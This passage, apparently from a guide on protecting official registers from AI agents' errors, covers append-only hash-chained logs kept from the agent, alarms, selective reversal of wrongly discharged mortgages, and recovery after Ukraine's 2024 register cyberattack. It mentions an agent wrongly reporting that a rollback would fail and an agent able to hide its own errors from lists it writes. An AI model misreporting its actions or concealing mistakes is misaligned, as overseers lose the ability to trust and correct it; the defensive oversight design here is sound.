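If each officer is unreachable on 10% of days, at least two of the three will be available 97% of the time. The true risk of theft is probably higher than 0.7%, because the same fraudulent email could deceive two officers. The full key also exists briefly on the computer that combines the parts. A system that requires two officers to log in and approve the deletion separately avoids this. The agent should have no access to the computer used in either method.

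### Keeping the log where the agent cannot edit it

After an agent makes a mistake, staff need the log of its actions to find and restore the entries it got wrong. The log should therefore be kept out of the agent's reach too.

Before sending each request to the database, the program that runs the agent should send it to a log under a separate account, using a credential that can add records but not read, change or delete them. The database should refuse any change without a receipt from the log. Otherwise the agent could keep working unrecorded when the log's disk is full. The drawback is that a fault in the log stops the agent.

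If the agent makes four requests per application, the example register's log gains 16,000 records a day. At two kilobytes each, that is 32 megabytes a day, or eight gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. Write-once storage, which Rule 17a-4 permits for brokers' records, would suit the log well because nobody has a good reason to edit it.

The log can also reveal tampering by linking its records, as a blockchain does:

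codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. If someone alters record 200 and recalculates its code, the code for record 201 no longer matches. Recalculating that one moves the mismatch to record 202, and so on to the end of the day.

Someone with full control of the log could recalculate all 16,000 codes in well under a second. The registry should therefore send the day's last code to another institution, such as the national archive. If someone then altered the log, it would no longer match the archive's code. The mismatch would show that the log had been changed but not what it contained before, so the registry still needs a locked copy.

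The log shouldn't contain working credentials. If the program records every request in full, it may save passwords too, and an agent allowed to read old logs while fixing an error could find one.

### How far the comparison with financial custody goes

Finance has a similar rule for clients' assets. In the United States, the SEC's custody rule generally requires an investment adviser with control over clients' money or securities to keep them with a qualified custodian, such as a bank or broker-dealer. Clients receive statements directly from the custodian at least every three months, and in many cases an accountant makes an unannounced check once a year. The custodian can belong to the same group as the adviser, though extra checks then apply. Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008, shows the danger of combining the two roles. His firm held the assets and produced the statements,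 so it could report holdings that didn't exist.

An agent in a registry is in the adviser's position. It can make changes within its limits, but another body should keep the copies and the log. Lenders should get their daily list of pending discharges from a program that reads the register directly, just as clients get statements from the custodian. An agent that has discharged the wrong mortgage could easily leave it off a list it wrote itself.

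The comparison doesn't extend to copying, because a share held by the custodian can't also be held by the adviser, whereas a register can be kept in several places at once. Each extra copy makes total loss less likely, but it also gives thieves another target. Backups don't help when thieves copy the data and leave the original in place. In July 2026, intruders copied data from Liechtenstein's register of the people who ultimately own companies, according to Teraz.sk's *HACKERI* (2026).

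Copies of a register can disagree. If the live register lists one owner and the archived copy lists another, the archive may be right or it may be out of date. The registry has to settle beforehand who decides between them and on what evidence, because a buyer can rely on only one version.

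## Finding and undoing a wrong change

Backups and logs are of little use until someone notices that the register is wrong. A false entry in the correct form can go unnoticed for years unless the registry looks for it.

### Alarms, comparisons and alerts

The simplest alarm counts removals. The example register receives 800 mortgage discharges a day, or 100 an hour over an eight-hour day. If they arrived independently, the hourly number would have a standard deviation of √100 = 10. An alarm set four standard deviations above the average, at 140 in any 60 minutes, would almost never go off by chance. If an agent made 1,200 wrong discharges an hour on top of the usual flow, the alarm would go off after about two minutes and about 40 wrong entries. Real applications cluster, for instance at month ends, so a registry should set the limit from its own past figures.

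Counting discharges won't reveal a fault that causes only a few wrong ones each day. If eight of the 800 daily discharges are wrong, the total is still 800. To find those eight, the registry has to compare the mortgages on its register with each lender's list of unpaid loans. An unpaid loan with no registered mortgage probably means a wrong discharge. A civil registry can check deaths against hospital records in the same way. A registered death with no matching hospital record or doctor's certificate is worth a phone call, although hospital records won't cover people who died at home.

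Alerting the owner works well for transfers but not for mortgage discharges, because few borrowers would report that their mortgage had been wrongly removed. A registry should send each alert to whoever stands to lose from the change, which for a discharge is the lender. When it records a death, it could write to the person named in case the record is wrong.

### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

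After an alarm, the agent's explanation of what happened may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, said a rollback would not work, but it did. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) points out that the data had survived in a layer the agent could not reach. Staff should therefore keep searching even if an agent reports that the data is gone.

Staff have to get the facts from the database's rows and from the log kept under a separate account, but the agent's explanation may suggest where to look. If the agent writes that it took "account closed" to mean "loan repaid", staff can search for entries based on letters that say "account closed".

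### The order of work

1. Stop the agent and revoke its credentials. Stopping it is not enough, because the surrounding program may start a new session.
2. Warn the people who rely on the register, starting with anyone who has taken a copy of an affected title since the fault began.
3. Find the time of the first wrong entry, which is often earlier than the first one that anyone reported.
4. Separate the wrong entries from the good ones.
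5. Block sales and new mortgages on the affected titles, then reverse the wrong entries.
6. Compare the result with records that the agent could not have changed.
7. Deal with the people who relied on a wrong entry.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a request can leave it unclear whether the request went through. Wang and colleagues warn that repeating the request can create a duplicate. Staff should check the result in the database before trying again.

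The warnings come early because a buyer may be about to pay. There may be fewer people to contact than expected. HM Land Registry issues 19.5 million copies a year for 27 million titles. At that rate, if a fault affected 6,000 titles, the registry would issue about 17 misleading copies per working day, and one member of staff could phone all of that day's recipients in an afternoon.

### Reversing 6,000 wrong discharges

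Suppose a lender moves to a new computer system and sends the example register 6,000 notices that it has closed the old account numbers. A clerk files them as discharge applications, and an agent working under a new instruction reads "closed" as "repaid". Staff had lifted the speed limit and switched off the alarm for the day because they expected a large batch. Between 10:00 and 15:00, the agent discharges 6,000 mortgages that borrowers are still repaying. At £180,000 each, the mortgages secure £1.08 billion. The lender queries the confirmations, and staff cut the agent off.

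Meanwhile, staff and other programs have been making valid entries since 09:00, at 500 an hour. The register therefore contains 3,000 good entries and 6,000 bad ones that are not in the latest snapshot, taken at 02:00. Mullins, who writes for database administrators, describes three ways to recover from this kind of fault.

| Method | The 6,000 wrong entries | The 3,000 valid entries |
|---|---|---|
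| Restore the snapshot and re-enter the valid work by hand | Disappear | Disappear, and take clerks 600 hours to re-enter at five an hour |
| Restore the snapshot and have a program redo the valid work | Disappear | Return, but may be missing from searches in the meantime |
| Reverse only the wrong entries | Stay visible, each with a compensating entry | Stay in force throughout |

Selective reversal is clearly best here. It also keeps the wrong entries as evidence, which the registry will need if anyone claims compensation.

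Staff can find the wrong entries by the credential used to make them. Of the 9,000 rows recorded since 02:00, 6,000 carry the agent's credential, and all 6,000 are wrong. If the agent had also handled other lenders' letters correctly that day, staff would also have to filter by lender or by the version of the instructions in force.

To check that the errors began at 10:00, they can compare 300 of the agent's earlier entries with the letters behind them. If all 300 are right, the earlier error rate is below about 1% by the rule of three. If any are wrong, the search should start earlier.

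Identifying an agent's entries is much harder if the agent shares a login with other software. *Ancora* (2025), a system for repairing websites after an attack, has to separate the attacker's database operations from those of other visitors, whose requests all go through a shared set of connections. While the attacker's request holds a connection, a single database worker process handles only that connection, so everything the worker does in that interval must come from the attacker. *Ancora* finds the interval in the system's records, extracts the operations and removes their effects while keeping everyone else's. A registry that gives each agent its own credential gets the same information with almost no extra work.

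Even a separate credential shows only which login made a change, not who used it. The Ukrainian computing magazine *Компьютерное Обозрение* reports in *Хакери атакують фахівців із доступом до державних реєстрів* that attackers trying to change official data have targeted people who work with state registers. A false entry made with a notary's stolen login would carry the same name as the notary's valid entries. Staff would have to tell them apart by time and device, or ask the notary.

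### Later changes to the same titles

Before cancelling a mortgage discharge, the program has to check whether anyone has since bought the house or lent against it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested recovery in files, a small database and web browsers. Success depended partly on what the software had saved beforehand and what had changed since.

Database researchers often treat any change that builds on a wrong one as damage too. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (2018) describes systems that trace all affected transactions and roll them back. *Transaction Log Based Application Error Recovery and Point In-Time Query* (2012) explains that a change can't be undone until the changes that depend on it have been undone.

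A registry can't simply roll back the purchase of someone who has paid for a house. But it can briefly stop other work while it assesses the damage, as the 2018 design does, so that the damage can't spread. In the example, the registry would only need to block sales and new mortgages on the 6,000 titles, and the rest of the register could stay open.

The number of the 6,000 titles that have new owners depends mostly on how soon the registry acts. If one title in 25 changes hands each year, about one of the 6,000 does so every working day.

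| When staff act | Valid entries that restoring the snapshot would erase | Affected titles sold |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 the same day | 3,000 | None or one |
| 5 working days later | 23,000 | About 5 |
| 62 working days later | 251,000 | About 60 |

After 62 working days, or about three months, 60 of the titles have been sold. If nobody has taken out a new mortgage on the other 5,940, a program can make the technical correction by posting compensating entries. It should then check the corrected titles against the lender's list of unpaid loans, which the agent could not change.

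The remaining 60 need individual attention. Some sellers will have repaid the lender from the sale price, which makes the discharge correct after all. In the other cases, the law of rectification and compensation determines whether the lender or the buyer bears the loss. If none of the 60 sellers had repaid, the debts would total £10.8 million.

The agent's own setup also needs repair before anyone restarts it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that going back to an earlier version should be a tested procedure and involves more than restoring the old instructions. It may also mean restoring the agent's settings, tool versions and stored memory. If the agent has saved a note that "closed" means "repaid", correcting only the instructions could leave the fault in place.

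### The attack on Ukraine's state registers

On 19 December 2024, a cyberattack disrupted the databases of Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, and the country had to recover whole registers at once. The ministry manages about 60 databases, including the registers of births, companies and property. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian military intelligence. Nothing suggests that an AI agent took part, but the recovery shows what happens when people can't use a register for weeks.

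According to The Record's *Ukraine's state registers hit with one of Russia's largest cyberattacks, officials say* (2024), the pro-Russian group XakNet claimed responsibility and said it had entered through the state enterprise that runs the registers and deleted both the main databases and backup copies in Poland. Justice minister Olha Stefanishyna confirmed that Ukraine kept data in several places and acknowledged that servers abroad could be affected. A security service official said the operator had backups and all the data was safe.

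Destruction on this scale was possible. Two months earlier, a Ukrainian group had deleted 89 million records, a third of Russia's archive of court cases, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian hacker attack on Russian judicial system in 2024* (2025).

In Ukraine, though, the ministry announced on 20 January 2025 that the last critical registers had been restored and no data had been lost (Interfax-Ukraine, *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack*, 2025). At least one good copy must have survived, which means the attackers' claim was false or incomplete. But officials had published no detailed analysis by then, so outsiders could not tell what had happened to the copies in Poland.

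Recovering all the data doesn't prove that nobody altered it. The MP leading the Ukrainian parliament's inquiry into the hack said that nothing had been changed or deleted, according to 112.ua's *Problems with apartment sales and fraud*. In The Kyiv Independent's *Massive Russian hack on Ukrainian database shows cracks in digitalization drive*, a specialist who coordinates the registers' integration said only that no changes had been confirmed. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025) advised property owners to check their entries once they could and to have their title documents ready.

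### The order in which the registers returned

Romanenko (2024) reports in *Russia's biggest cyber attack on Ukraine* that the ministry planned to validate its backups before loading them, and that it announced the order of restoration on 23 December. The ministry kept to that order.

| Date | Days after the attack | What returned |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December | 11 | Powers of attorney, inheritance and special forms for notaries' documents |
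| 4 January | 16 | Births, marriages, divorces, name changes and deaths |
| 9 January | 21 | Companies and other organisations |
| 20 January | 32 | Property rights, debts secured on movable property, enforcement of court decisions and several others |

On 22 December 2024, a deputy minister expected Ukraine's state registers to be fully restored within two weeks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Full restoration of state registries expected within weeks* (2024). The restoration took just over four weeks. Ukrinform's *Ministry of Justice explains why registry of legal acts not operational* (2025) reports that even then, the register of legal acts was still offline for security checks.

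During the outage, civil registry offices recorded births, marriages and deaths on paper. In the first five days after their register reopened, staff entered more than 36,000 records and cleared the paper backlog, according to UNN's *All paper records entered into State Register of Civil Status Acts* (2025). Notaries could still certify wills and powers of attorney. They had five business days to enter these documents once their registers were back, according to Kryzhnyi's *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024). Until a notary did so, a search of the restored register could miss a power of attorney signed during the outage.

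Property sales couldn't move to paper in the same way, because a buyer can't safely pay without checking who owns the house. Sales, gifts, leases and mortgage contracts therefore stopped, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*.

When the property register came back on 20 January, the ministry still limited notaries' and registrars' access to it. Enforcement officers first had to update the encumbrances, which are claims on a property such as a court's seizure of a debtor's house, as Ukrainian News Agency's *Access of notaries and state registrars to State Register* reports. This order was sensible because a debtor might otherwise have sold a house before its seizure appeared on the register. A land registry recovering from an agent's mistake should likewise restore any missing mortgages before it reopens the affected titles to buyers.

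Mortgage lending gives a rough idea of the cost of the outage. Ukrainian banks issued 672 million hryvnias in mortgages in December, a third less than in November. The central bank called the outage an additional factor, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Banks issued mortgage loans worth UAH 672 million in December* (2025), but a subsidised loan scheme had also slowed down. Lending rose by 29% in January, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Real estate under the sirens* (2025), even though the property register was closed for more of January than of December. The outage therefore probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though some of January's loans may have been delayed from December.

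Other institutions had to stop some work too. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, an international body that records claims for war damage, takes some of its evidence from the state registers. The day after the attack, it announced that it had stopped accepting new claims but was still processing existing ones (*Register's Claims Data Unaffected by Recent Cyberattack in Ukraine*, 2024). A registry should know in advance which bodies depend on its data, so that it can warn them within hours.

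In April 2025, Ukraine's cybersecurity coordination centre decided that state bodies must keep backups inside the country, though they may keep others abroad (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine's Digital Sovereignty*, 2025). The head of the state cyber agency later gave a different lesson, which was to isolate backups from live systems (RIA, *Head of SSSCIP*).

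### A restoration drill

A registry that times a rehearsal can forecast how long recovery will take better than Ukraine's ministry did. Research on agents offers few ready-made measures of recovery. Ding and colleagues note that two well-known tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, score whether an action was right, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

For the drill, staff load a recent backup onto machines with no connection to the live register. Someone who takes no part in the recovery adds a day's 4,000 valid entries and hides 300 wrong discharges among them, most under the agent's credential and some under a staff login. The recovery team has to find and reverse the wrong discharges. The organiser then deletes the whole test database, and the team has to restore it. The pass marks below are suggestions for the example register, not an industry standard.

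| Measure | How to measure it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop the agent | From the alarm to the first request that the database refuses | 2 minutes |
| Selective reversal | Wrong discharges missed, plus valid entries cancelled by mistake | None |
| Time to recover | From the deletion until people can search the register and staff can make entries | 8 hours |
| Work lost | Valid entries missing after the restoration | At most 100 |
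| Accuracy | Sampled entries that match the deeds or letters behind them | 300 out of 300 |

Eight hours is one working day, so 4,000 applications would be waiting when the register reopened. The limit of 100 lost entries assumes that the backup system fetches new entries every five minutes. Recovery time has to be measured until people can use the register, because Slovakia's registry had all its data back before it had machines to run the register on.

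If the restoration had damaged 1% of entries, a sample of 300 would include at least one damaged entry 95% of the time. At four minutes per entry, checking the sample takes 20 hours. If staff find two mismatches, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. Some mismatches may be old mistakes, so staff should look up the same entries in the copy from before the drill. The sample should also include many recent entries, which are the most likely to go missing.

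The team should also rehearse clearing the backlog. If the example register closed for about 22 working days, as Ukraine's property register did, 17,600 mortgage discharges would be waiting when it reopened. An agent limited to 120 an hour can make 960 in an eight-hour day, only 160 more than the 800 that arrive each day, so catching up would take 110 working days. Managers would be under great pressure to lift the limit, which is how the 6,000 wrong discharges happened in the example. Running the agent around the clock at the same limit would clear the backlog in under nine working days, provided the alarm can stop it at night without waiting for a person.
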